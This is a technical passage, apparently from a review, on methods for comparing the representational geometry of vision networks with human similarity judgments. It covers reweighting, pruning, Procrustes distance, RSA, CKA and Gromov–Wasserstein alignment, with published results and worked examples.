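A full map is more manageable if it must pass through a small number of dimensions. In *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) introduced SimDR, a method that trains a linear layer to reduce VGG-19's 4,096 activations to between 1 and 64 numbers, whose dot products predict human similarity ratings. Unlike principal component analysis, SimDR uses the human ratings to choose its directions.

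On new pictures from Peterson and colleagues' sets, six dimensions gave an R² of 0.60 for animals and 0.49 for the mixed set, compared with 0.58 and 0.37 for the full unweighted layer. Scores leveled off at about 10 to 20 dimensions. For animals, the strongest dimension ran from non-mammals to mammals. With only two dimensions, the method separated primates from everything else, and adding dimensions revealed finer groups.

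With 64 dimensions, SimDR fits 262,144 weights, yet in all six sets it scored lower than the method that fits one weight per feature (for animals, 0.64 against 0.74). More weights don't guarantee better predictions when there are only 120 pictures to learn from. SimDR also can't use negative weights, whereas the other method can.

Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023), in a longer paper with the same title, asked whether so few dimensions were enough only because the picture sets were small. They replaced the human ratings with similarities computed from the network itself, and found that the number of dimensions needed hardly grew as they added pictures. This suggests that the network's features are highly redundant. The method lost accuracy when it compressed word vectors in the same way, so the result doesn't come from the method alone.

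SimDR shows that a small part of the layer, suitably mixed, predicts the ratings about as well as the whole layer. Its outputs are also ordinary coordinates, so researchers can compare them directly with X. These results don't establish that people judge animals on six dimensions, because noisy ratings of 120 pictures can't reveal a dimension that separates only a few of them. The much larger THINGS data support 66 dimensions across a wider range of objects.

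### Predicting human coordinates

Researchers can also skip the similarity ratings and predict each object's human coordinates from its activations. Each human dimension has its own regression, with one weight per feature and a constant. Like Procrustes analysis, this fits the network points to the human ones, but the regression can stretch, shrink or discard any direction in the network's space.

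Bechberger and Kühnberger (2021), in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 60 line drawings of everyday objects. An earlier study had collected visual similarity ratings from 62 people and used MDS to turn them into a four-dimensional configuration. Bechberger and Kühnberger trained convolutional networks on sketches, either to classify them or to reproduce them from a compressed code (an autoencoder). They then predicted the human coordinates from the networks' features with lasso regression, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to zero. They made many distorted copies of each drawing but kept these together when splitting the data, so the test drawings were new.

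The table compares this result with how well each network's own distances matched the human ratings, measured by a rank correlation.

| Network | Rank correlation of its own distances | R² for human coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, standard settings | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Classifier, settings chosen for agreement with people | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Autoencoder, standard settings | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Autoencoder, best at reproducing drawings | 0.30 | 0.26 |

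Networks can rank in opposite orders depending on whether their distances are compared with human judgments directly or after regression reweights their features. The classifier whose original distances agreed best with human judgments was not the one from which regression recovered the most. The better autoencoder also had slightly more human-like distances than the standard classifier, but regression recovered only half as much from it.

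The autoencoders also show why it matters that the recovery is linear. A network that can redraw a picture must retain much about its shape, but a weighted sum of its activations may still fail to extract what people see. A good regression score requires this information to be fairly accessible.

Training a classifier from scratch to predict the coordinates and classify sketches at the same time raised R² to 0.58. This changes the features themselves instead of only reweighting them. Bechberger and Kühnberger consider their scores too low for practical use and point to the score of about 0.77 that Sanders and Nosofsky obtained by further training a larger network on 360 rocks. That study had six times as many pictures, so the difference is weak evidence about whether shape is harder to predict.

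### Transferring human judgments into newer models

All these studies used networks from the mid-2010s or small ones trained on sketches. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used newer vision models, mostly vision transformers, which have largely replaced convolutional networks in large vision systems. Its method, AligNet, has two stages.

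First, the researchers fitted an affine map (a full linear map plus a shift) of features from SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to the THINGS judgments. They used people's choices and estimates of how divided people were about each triplet. SigLIP has 1,152 features, so the map has about 1.3 million parameters. A penalty pulls the linear part toward a uniform change of scale, which would preserve the shape of the network's configuration. The penalty therefore limits how far the map can depart from a similarity transformation, but it also discourages rotations, which would preserve the shape too.

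The map raised SigLIP's accuracy on the odd-one-out task from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits accuracy to 66.7%, so SigLIP went from about a third of the way between those two figures to 85%. Its features already contained most of the information needed to predict people's choices, but the original distances between objects didn't reflect it well.

In the second stage, the researchers used the altered SigLIP to generate judgments on 10 million triplets of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained other models to reproduce those judgments. This training could change every weight in a model but penalized large departures from the starting values.

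To test the results, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people, using three kinds of triplet.

| Pictures in the triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

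The models could exceed the agreement among people because the target was the majority choice, and individuals often chose differently. The largest gains were for pictures from different categories. In one model, lizards had been close to plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds, and after training they were closer to other animals. The gains were smaller within categories, where the best original model was already at 63%.

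The training also brought the models closer to people in ways it had not directly targeted. For pictures from different categories, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. With only one labeled example per category, classification improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers.

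The two stages support different conclusions. SigLIP's improvement shows that a linear map can recover human similarity from its features. The other models' improvement shows that they can learn a more human-like geometry, which their own distances now reflect because the training changed the models themselves. But this geometry comes from human judgments, so it isn't evidence that learning to classify or caption pictures produces human-like similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't report M². Given the uneven gains, it would be worth computing within categories, because moving whole categories into better positions could lower M² without improving the arrangement inside them.

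### Wrong weights or irrelevant features?

Peterson and colleagues' results suggest that networks learn features people use but weight them incorrectly, in which case researchers should adjust the weights. Tarigopula and colleagues propose instead that the relevant features already have about the right weights but are diluted by irrelevant ones, which researchers should then remove.

The best evidence for dilution is that pruning works without reweighting the features it keeps. Tarigopula and colleagues also ran ridge regression on their own divisions of the six picture sets, and pruning beat it every time, with an average R² of 0.51 against 0.43. When they reweighted the features that pruning had kept, predictions got worse in all six sets, with R² for vegetables falling from 0.41 to 0.30. Reweighting random sets of the same size often helped, so the small number of features did not cause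 the drop.

Pruning's advantage looks smaller next to the original reweighting results. Peterson and colleagues' published scores for new pictures average 0.49, close to pruning's 0.51, and they started from a lower unweighted average. The two papers divided the pictures and prepared the activations differently, so neither comparison is decisive. Tarigopula and colleagues' version of ridge regression may have been a weak one.

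Pruning's success is also doubtful evidence that the weights are right. Selection is a form of reweighting that allows only weights of 0 and 1, so with unlimited judgments the best free weights could never do worse than the best selection. Pruning can do better only because limited data make free weights harder to estimate, and a failure to improve on the pruned set may have the same cause. In that test, the regression had to estimate hundreds of weights from the same 96 pictures already used for the selection.

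Tarigopula and colleagues also report that ridge weights cut VGG-19's classification accuracy from 72.7% to 9.4%, whereas pruned versions still reached 56% to 66%. The drop seems to come mainly from negative weights, which reverse the sign of an activation before it reaches the final layer. Lasso regression without negative weights gave accuracy only slightly lower than pruning did.

The evidence that the weights are wrong is stronger where data are plentiful. With 112,784 judgments of birds, a full map clearly outperformed one weight per feature, and with 4.7 million THINGS judgments, an affine map came close to the ceiling. But neither study tried pruning, and a full map can suppress irrelevant directions as well as rescale relevant ones. Testing pruning and reweighting on increasingly large samples of the THINGS judgments would be a fairer comparison. If dilution is the whole explanation,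 reweighting should eventually match pruning as the data grow but never outperform it.

The two views may be closer than they appear. Peterson and colleagues suggest that when people compare only fruits, some features become more important and others less, while the network has to distinguish a thousand kinds of object at once. Bavaresco and colleagues likewise argue that each category needs its own part of the feature space. Both explanations fit the finding that weights learned on one category don't work on another. Neither implies that a single correction would fix the network for all objects.

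### Choosing what to do with the features

Researchers should leave the features unchanged when the question is whether a network's own geometry resembles people's. M² for the whole layer should be the main result in any such study and is the fairest basis for comparing networks, because it can't benefit from human judgments that the network never received.

Selection is better when researchers want to know which features matter, or when they have too few judgments to estimate thousands of weights. The features it keeps are unchanged, so researchers can still examine what each one responds to. But if what people respond to is spread across many units, selection can't isolate it, so a poor result doesn't mean the information is missing from the network.

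Reweighting is useful for predicting how people would judge new pictures and for finding out whether a network contains some information at all, such as the hue that seemed to be missing from ResNet-50's points for the rocks. One weight per feature is a reasonable start with about a hundred pictures. A full map needs far more data, or a limit on its number of dimensions like the one in SimDR.

Whichever method they use, researchers should test the result on held-out objects without refitting, and should fit and test raw pixels and an untrained network in the same way. The average brightness of a picture is a weighted sum of its pixels, so a regression could recover perceived lightness quite well without any network. If the trained network does no better than these controls, its success reflects the flexibility of the fitted map or the simplicity of the judgments.

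If M² is large for the untouched layer but small after reweighting, the layer contains the relevant information but weights it differently than people do. If M² is large in both cases, the network may lack the information, it may contain the information in a form that no linear map can recover, or the fit may need more judgments. Repeating the analysis with half the training objects helps test the last possibility. If M² on new objects is still falling as the training set grows, it is too early to attribute the mismatch to the network.

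## Choosing between Procrustes distance and other measures

Reweighting can turn a poor match into a good one because it ignores some differences that Procrustes analysis measures. Every similarity measure ignores some differences. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than 30 measures and argue that a measure should ignore exactly the differences that don't matter for the question being studied. The main alternatives to Procrustes distance for comparing networks with people are RSA, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), linear regression and Gromov–Wasserstein alignment.

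### The formulas

In RSA, if hᵢⱼ is the human distance between objects i and j, gᵢⱼ is the network's, and h̄ and ḡ are the averages over all pairs, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢⱼ − h̄)(gᵢⱼ − ḡ) / √( Σ(hᵢⱼ − h̄)² · Σ(gᵢⱼ − ḡ)² )

The rank version replaces each distance with its rank from smallest to largest, and gives tied distances their average rank. Both versions can use the judged dissimilarities directly, without MDS.

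Linear CKA compares dot products instead of distances:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the centred tables, as before. CKA is 1 if the two configurations have the same shape and 0 if no human dimension correlates with any network feature.

Linear regression predicts the human coordinates from the network's features:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YW‖² / ‖X‖²

Here W is the table of weights that minimizes the error. Regression has more freedom than Procrustes analysis, so on the objects used for fitting, R² is never lower than the Procrustes fit. Regression also gives different results depending on which set of points predicts the other. If a network has color, shape and background features of equal spread, those features predict the human square perfectly, but the human points account for only two thirds of the network's spread.

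All these measures compare the human cup with the network's cup. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment doesn't use the object labels, and searches for the matching of objects that makes the two sets of distances agree best. It minimizes

cost = Σ (hᵢⱼ − gₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Γᵢₖ is the weight with which human object i is matched to network object k, and each row and column of Γ adds up to 1/n. If the program matches people's cup to the network's mug and people's hammer to the network's hammer, the cost includes the difference between the human cup-hammer distance and the network's mug-hammer distance. Researchers can then check how many objects the program matched correctly.

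| Measure | Ignores, besides shifts, rotations and reflections | Still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Uniform scale | Proportions among the distances |
| RSA, Pearson | Scale, and any constant added to every distance | How far each distance is from the average |
| RSA, rank | Any change that keeps the pairs in order | The order of the pairs |
| CKA | Uniform scale | Dot products, especially along the longest dimensions |
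| Regression | Any stretching or mixing of the network's features, and any features it doesn't need | Whether weighted sums of features give the human coordinates |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | Which object is which | The distances, including their scale |

Rotating the features leaves RSA results unchanged only with some distance measures, such as Euclidean distance. Many studies instead use 1 minus the correlation between two pictures' activations. Calculating the correlation involves subtracting each picture's average activation, and rotation can change that average and therefore the result.

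### Two networks in opposite order

The worked example compares a square arrangement of objects from human judgments with a rectangular one from a network. The human distances are 2 along the four sides and 2.83 along the two diagonals. The network's distances are 2 between objects of the same color, 4 between objects of the same kind, and 4.47 along the diagonals.

The table also scores the six-feature network from the discussion of feature selection, which matches the human square exactly except for four unrelated features.

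| Measure | Rectangle | Rectangle, average over all 24 object orders | Six-feature network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes fit | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Pearson correlation of distances | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.87 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Regression R² | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein cost (0 is perfect) | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.005 |

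The rectangle matches people better by Procrustes analysis, and the six-feature network matches them better by every other measure except regression, which can't distinguish the two networks. The rectangle has the right features in the wrong proportions, while the six-feature network has the right proportions but also a lot of unrelated variation. Which network is more like people depends on which of these faults matters more.

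CKA and the Procrustes fit differ because CKA uses squared lengths to compute a cosine, while the Procrustes fit squares the cosine itself. The human square is equally long in color and shape, while the rectangle is twice as long in color as in shape. When the dimensions line up like this, the Procrustes cosine is the cosine of the angle between the lists of lengths, (1, 1) and (2, 1). This cosine is 0.95, and squaring it gives the fit of 0.90. In dot products, a dimension twice as long counts four times as much, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between (1, 1) and (4, 1), which is 0.86.

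This squaring can also hide missing dimensions. Suppose the human points have one dimension of length 3 and seven of length 1, and a network reproduces only the long one. CKA is 0.96, but the Procrustes fit is only 9/16, or 0.56, because the network misses the other 7/16 of the squared spread.

The Pearson correlation is low for the rectangle because it subtracts the average distance and compares only the differences that remain. The human distances vary little, so the network's unequal sides have a large effect. The subtraction also explains the six-feature network's perfect score, because the extra features raise the average distance without changing the pattern of differences from it.

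The rank correlation for the rectangle is below 1 only because of ties. All four sides are equally long in the human data, but two are longer in the network's features. The rank correlation would rise to 1.00 if color mattered very slightly more than shape to people, and fall to 0.50 if it mattered very slightly less. The Procrustes fit would hardly change in either case. When many human distances are nearly equal, noise in the judgments can therefore change the rank correlation a lot.

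Regression gives the rectangle a perfect score because it can halve the color feature. It also gives the six-feature network a perfect score, but that score is meaningless because six features can fit any arrangement of four objects.

The Gromov–Wasserstein costs in the table come from configurations scaled to a squared spread of 1. For the rectangle, eight matchings share the lowest cost, because rotating or reflecting the human square leaves its distances unchanged. On average, these eight match one object in four correctly, which is no better than guessing. When a configuration has such symmetries, its distances can't determine which object is which, however well the network fits it.

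Raw scores from different measures can't be compared directly because their averages over all object orders differ. A CKA of 0.57 is ordinary for these shapes when the labels are shuffled, whereas a correlation of 0.57 would be well above average. Random features inflate CKA in larger samples too. If the human points have eight equal dimensions, a very large set of random features gives a CKA of about √(8/(n − 1)), which is 0.53 for 30 objects and 0.15 for 360. The corresponding Procrustes fits are 0.28 and 0.02. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that CKA can be spuriously high when there are many features relative to the number of samples. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point to a corrected estimator for such cases.

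### Mathematical links

RSA and CKA compare tables of object pairs, while regression aligns coordinates. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* shows that Procrustes distance does both. Let A = XXᵀ and B = YYᵀ be the tables of dot products between objects. The sum of singular values S, which determines M², is also

S = tr[ (A^½ B A^½)^½ ]

where A^½ is the table that gives A when multiplied by itself, with no negative eigenvalues. Without scaling, the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between A and B, a measure that physicists use in quantum information theory. Researchers can therefore compute M² from dot products alone, without finding a rotation or padding X with zeros.

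The same paper derives limits on how far CKA and the Procrustes fit can differ. If the human points have a dimensions, the network points have b, and m is the smaller of the two, then

CKA / √(ab) ≤ Procrustes fit ≤ m · CKA

A CKA score only loosely limits the Procrustes fit. With eight dimensions on each side, a CKA of 0.5 is compatible with any Procrustes fit from 0.06 to 1, so you can't use a published CKA score in place of M².

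Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret CKA in terms of decoding. Suppose each object has an arbitrary number, such as a price, and we estimate it from a weighted sum of each system's coordinates. If the fitting penalizes large weights, CKA is the normalized average agreement between the two systems' estimates over all such tasks. A small Procrustes distance implies that the estimates are similar on average, but the reverse holds only when the points vary along few dimensions. CKA is therefore a reasonable choice for testing whether similar information is easy to read out from both systems, while M² is a stricter test of their geometry.

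### Do the measures track real differences between networks?

Researchers can't determine mathematically which differences matter, so they have tested the measures on networks with known differences. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* started this work in 2021, using the language model BERT and small image classifiers. It tested whether the distance between two representations predicted how differently they performed.

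One test deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the weakest. For the last layer of BERT, the change measured by CKA exceeded the difference between two training runs only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance passed the same threshold after about 85% of the components were gone, when accuracy was 70%. The example with one long and seven short dimensions would lead us to expect this weakness in CKA.

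Across all the language tests, the average rank correlation with differences in performance was 0.58 for Procrustes distance and 0.56 for CKA. For images, the averages were 0.30 and 0.31, respectively. Procrustes distance was the more consistent measure, but neither did well on the hardest tests, which compared networks that differed only in their random starting points by their accuracy on unusual inputs.

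Larger benchmarks have not identified a single best measure. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran six tests on 24 measures, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half. CKA came first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for vision, which few researchers use, was the overlap between each picture's nearest neighbors in the two networks.

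The results for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, depend heavily on the test. The first two rows give each measure's rank correlation with differences in the networks' outputs. The next three show how well each measure separated groups of networks trained in different ways, where 1 is perfect. The last row gives each measure's rank correlation with the distance between layers.

| Test | Procrustes | CKA | RSA | Regression |
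|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Difference in predicted probabilities | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Training on correct or random labels | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Training with misleading shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Training on altered pictures | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Distance between layers | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

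The Procrustes column uses configurations scaled to the same total spread. Without that scaling, the score for altered pictures fell from 0.71 to 0.58, so the decision to scale, which papers often don't mention, can matter as much as the choice of measure.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested whether similarity measures could distinguish families of vision models, using 35 models trained on the same image dataset. For each measure, they computed how many standard deviations separated the similarities within families from those between families. RSA scored 3.95, CKA 3.91, Procrustes alignment 2.96 and regression 2.09. The pattern was much the same for responses from different regions of the human visual cortex. More flexible alignments separated the families less well, as one would expect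 if the fitting removes some of the differences between families.

Their Procrustes score was the average correlation between matched units on held-out pictures, which is unaffected by differences in the units' spread, so M² might have done better or worse. The criterion is also debatable because it assumes that models of one family should cluster together. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Measuring the Measures*, an earlier version of the study, that this is a human assumption, since different designs may produce similar representations.

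*From Layers to Networks* (2026) evaluates its own measures on the 2024 benchmark and describes the performance of similarity measures as "very task-dependent". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that similar representations are sufficient for similar behavior but not necessary. A good measure of geometry may therefore find large differences between networks that perform identically, which limits what tests of this kind can establish. None of these benchmarks uses people's similarity judgments, so they can show what each measure detects but not which one best captures human-like similarity.

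### Matching 1,854 objects without labels

Takahashi and colleagues used Gromov–Wasserstein alignment to test whether networks resemble people object by object or only in broad categories. They compared human distances, taken from the THINGS judgments of 1,854 objects, with those from 24 trained models and three untrained designs. Of the trained models, eight were trained to match pictures with captions (CLIP), six on category labels, five on pictures alone, and five on pictures alone and then on labels.

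RSA showed only small differences between most of these groups. The correlation with human distances was about 0.5 for CLIP models and about 0.4 for models trained with labels and most models trained on pictures alone. The exception in the last group was a model trained to fill in hidden patches of pictures, which had a correlation of about 0.1.

Different kinds of agreement can produce the same correlation. Suppose half the variance in human distances comes from whether two objects belong to the same category, and the other half from finer differences unrelated to the categories. A model that reproduces only one of these halves correlates with the human distances at √0.5, or about 0.71, whichever half it is. If it reproduces only the categories, all the animals are interchangeable, so no method could match its dog to the dog in the human data from distances alone. The finer differences,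 however, might be enough to identify individual objects.

The program searched for a good matching 500 times for each model, from random starting points and with different settings. Takahashi and colleagues report the matching with the lowest objective value and, separately, the one with the most correct matches. For category scores, they used 20 broad categories, such as animals, tools and food, which covered 1,283 of the objects.

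| Training | Correct objects, lowest cost | Correct objects, best of 500 | Correct category, best of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with captions | About 20% for the best models | About 10% or more for most | Over 40% for most |
| Labels, with or without earlier training on pictures alone | About 10% for the best models | About 10% for most | Over 40% for most |
| Pictures alone, by comparing pictures | Chance | At most 1.5% | About 25% |
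| Pictures alone, by filling in hidden patches | Chance | Chance | About 15%, which is chance |

The best single result was 26.2%, for a CLIP vision transformer. Its wrong matches were often objects with related meanings. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures alone matched none of the 1,854 objects at the lowest value of the matching objective, although its correlation with people was close to that of networks trained with labels.

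A separate analysis grouped the objects by the models' own distances. Models that had learned by comparing pictures formed groups that matched the human categories about as well as the groups formed by models trained with labels. The models trained without labels had therefore still learned much of the broad structure. But they didn't arrange the categories, or the objects inside them, enough like people do for the program to match them correctly to the human ones.

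Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps models learn precise object representations. The clearest evidence comes from ResNet-101 networks with the same design and training pictures. One trained on ImageNet pictures alone stayed at chance, while one that then learned the pictures' labels reached about 10%, so the labels made the difference. However, labels also group pictures by kind of object, and that may help more than any connection with language. The CLIP models were trained on captions and on different pictures, so their advantage is harder to explain. Takahashi and colleagues also suggest that the odd-one-out task encourages people to judge by meaning, which would favor models trained with words.

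Unsupervised alignment can select the wrong matching. For many models trained with labels or captions, the matching that best fit the distances was no more accurate than chance, while another of the 500 matchings paired about 10% of objects correctly. Researchers can identify that better matching only by checking it against the true labels, so it isn't strictly a result of unsupervised alignment. It shows that the models contain some object-level structure, but a wrong matching fit their distances slightly better. Aligning one half of the human judgments with the other half would show how many correct matches to expect from a perfect model.

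M² can also be small just because both spaces separate the same categories. Shuffling objects within their categories tests for finer agreement without a difficult search. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment is a stricter test, because it succeeds only if the distances are enough to identify each object among all the others.

### Which measure answers which question

Different measures can give opposite impressions of the same data. Hu and colleagues found low Procrustes disparity between language models' representations of numbers in different tasks. Shuffling raised the disparity to between 0.077 and 0.273, so the match was not accidental. Yet the main directions of variation in one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variance in another. The points representing the numbers form a similar shape in each task but lie in different directions, and Procrustes analysis ignores that difference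 in direction.

M² on the unmodified features is a good main measure for comparing networks with people, with rank-based RSA as a check. The other measures suit narrower questions.

| Question | Measure | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Are the network's distances proportional to people's? | Procrustes distance | Reading M² without its chance level and noise ceiling |
| Do people and the network rank pairs in the same order? | Rank-based RSA | Treating the right order as the right distances, or trusting the order of near-ties |
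| Do the distances follow the same pattern when the ratings have no true zero? | Pearson RSA | Mistaking agreement about categories for agreement about objects |
| Do the strongest dimensions agree? | CKA | Missing weaker dimensions, or using too few objects |
| Does the network contain the information people use? | Regression, tested on held-out objects | Crediting the network with weights learned from people |
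| Could the distances alone identify each object? | Gromov–Wasserstein alignment | Reporting the best matching found with the true labels, or blaming the network for a failed search |
| Do people and the network make the same choices? | A direct comparison of their choices | Inferring the answer from any measure of geometry |

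## What a close match shows about representation

Suppose a network has passed every check so far, with an M² close to the noise ceiling and far below the values for shuffled objects, raw pixels and an untrained network. The claim that this network represents objects as people do could mean any of four things, and M² directly supports only one of them.

| Claim | Does a small M² establish it? | Further test |
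|---|---|---|
| People and the network have the same geometry over these objects | Yes, within the noise of the judgments | None |
| They have the same geometry over new objects | No | Apply the fitted rotation and scale, unchanged, to held-out objects |
| They rely on the same features | No | Use pictures that separate properties which normally occur together |
| They process pictures in the same way | No | Intervene on the features and compare the effects |

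The claim about these objects follows from a close match because it restates what M² measures, but it applies only to one layer of the network and one kind of judgment.

A match over 100 photographs of kitchen objects is a reason to expect a match for other photographs from the same collection. It gives little evidence of a match for animals, sketches, or cups seen from below. Bootstrapping over objects doesn't add to that evidence, because it resamples only the kinds of object already in the set.

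Two systems rely on the same features if they respond to the same properties of a picture, such as an object's outline or texture. The claim that they process pictures in the same way is stronger, because they could extract those properties through different steps. For instance, an extra layer that only rotates the activations leaves M² unchanged. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, a study of human visual cortex, found that networks with different designs fitted the brain data equally well once researchers had trained them and fitted them to it, so a good fit couldn't single out one design. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues conclude that networks and the brain may share representational content but probably learn it by different mechanisms.

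### Different features, same geometry

The main objection to inferring shared features comes from simulations in *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022). The simulations showed that RSA could score systems as very similar even when they used different properties of the same pictures.

Their simplest example uses 100 points in a plane instead of pictures. The points form two clusters and are compared by two rules, one based on the straight-line distance between two points and the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. With clusters centered at (1, 8) and (8, 1), points that are far apart also lie in different directions, so the two tables of similarities are highly correlated. With clusters centered at (1, 1) and (8, 8), which lie in the same direction, the correlation is low.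 The rules are the same in both cases, so the high correlation came from the choice of points.

The next simulation used VGG-16 networks and photographs from ten categories. One network was trained on ordinary photographs, and the others on copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained with the pixel classified pictures perfectly when it was present and no better than chance when it was absent, so they had learned to rely on the pixel alone.

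Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the ordinary network's distances between categories, with a rank correlation above 0.9. On pictures containing the pixel, the RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary network was almost as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The pixel network's score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the distances between categories.

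The same method also produced matches with brain data. For 3,200 images shown to macaques, a network that relied on a small added patch matched the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. To imitate human cortex, the researchers placed the pixels without using brain data. They put the pixels for animate things close together, away from those for inanimate things, and grouped faces and bodies within the animate part. The resulting network matched human responses to 92 images as well as an ordinarily trained one. Networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored lower.

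These simulations show that a high score can come from the wrong features. Dujmović and colleagues also call the resulting error "not just possible but also probable", but that is harder to establish with pixels that researchers placed by hand. To produce the same error, a natural confound would also need distances that follow the category hierarchy. Texture and color might meet this condition, since cats and dogs both have fur and ships and airplanes don't, but the simulations don't measure how often they do.

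### Does the objection apply to Procrustes distance?

Dujmović and colleagues report rank correlations rather than M², and Procrustes distance is more sensitive to proportions than rank correlation is. Whether their objection also applies to M² depends on how the pictures affect it.

1. M² depends only on the dot products between human points and the dot products between network points. Nothing in the calculation records which property of a picture produced them.
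2. If two properties take the same values across all the pictures, a network can use one in place of the other without changing its points. M² is then the same for both networks, so the objection applies in principle.
3. An imperfect imitation has a harder time, because M² requires the right proportions and not just the right order. The position of a pixel has two coordinates, so points built from positions alone can reproduce only the share of the target's spread along two dimensions. If the ten categories were equally far apart, that share would be 2/9, or 22%. A trained network could, however, turn the positions into a configuration with more dimensions.
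4. Categories make imitation easier again. As in the earlier example of animals and tools, a network can score well from the differences between categories alone, even if it can't tell any two members of a category apart.

The objection therefore carries over, although some imitations that fool rank-based RSA would fail under M².

Human and network points can match even when people and the network respond to different features. Suppose the red cup and bowl stand on a wooden table and the blue cup and bowl stand on a white one. People respond to color and kind of object, while the network responds to the table and kind of object. The network's points still form the same square as the human ones, so M² is 0.

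A test on new pictures can still miss the error. Suppose the researchers swap the tables, so that the red objects are on white and the blue ones on wood. If they fit the network points again, M² is still 0, because the swap only reflects the square. RSA also shows a perfect match, because all the distances stay the same. But if the researchers keep the rotation and scale from the original pictures, M² is 2, twice what they would get by placing every object at the center. They can keep the old alignment only because Procrustes analysis works with coordinates.

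The better design is to photograph each object on both tables. If people ignore the tables, M² over all eight pictures is 0.75 even after refitting, and the Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances falls from 1 to 0.125.

Some philosophers would reject the objection because they hold that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations. On this view, called holism, two systems with the same distances have the same representations by definition. Shepard's second-order isomorphism is close to this idea. Dujmović and colleagues accept that their results are no problem for a holist, but say that psychologists usually want to know whether a system uses shape or texture. Even for a holist, a close match on the tested pictures isn't enough, because the relevant relations include those among untested pictures. The pixel network's match, for example, disappears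 when someone removes the pixel.

### Categories as a rival explanation

A network can also match human similarity judgments mainly because both separate the same kinds of object. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, using 92 pictures of people, animals, natural objects and manufactured objects, and similarity judgments from the 16 people in Mur and colleagues' arrangement study.

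Other people supplied labels for the pictures. Some labels named visible properties, such as "eye" or "red", and others named categories, such as "face" or "animal". After merging labels that nearly always occurred together, the researchers had 120 visual dimensions and 114 category dimensions. They reweighted these dimensions and the features in each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16 to predict the judgments. They then tested the predictions on held-out pictures.

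The last layer of each network did better than most of the models built from visible properties. But the models built from broad and everyday categories beat every layer of both networks, and adding network features to the full category model did not improve it. VGG-16 predicted similarity no better than AlexNet, although it made far fewer classification errors.

The task may have favored categories. Fifteen of the 16 people reported arranging the pictures by category, which is a natural strategy for a set containing faces, fruits and tools. The result therefore shows that a network can do well on a varied set without capturing anything beyond categories, but not that networks capture nothing else. In the pruning studies, networks also predicted ratings within sets of only animals or only furniture, though these sets contain subgroups too.

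In *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, Mukherjee and Rogers (2024) ran a similar test with a Procrustes score. They used 128 sketches of birds, dogs, cars and chairs, and 64 abstract shapes that nobody could recognize. People chose which of two drawings was more like a third, and the researchers used these choices to place each drawing as a point in two dimensions. They then reduced each network's features to three dimensions, used regression to predict the human points from them, and computed the Procrustes fit between the predicted and actual points. Because regression reweights the features, these scores don't measure the networks' own geometry.

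| Source of the prediction | Fit, sketches | Fit, abstract shapes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| VGG-19 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformer trained to classify | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Category labels | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Labels for the parts drawn | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Blurred image (low spatial frequencies) | 0.22 | 0.48 |
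| Fine detail (high spatial frequencies) | 0.17 | 0.34 |
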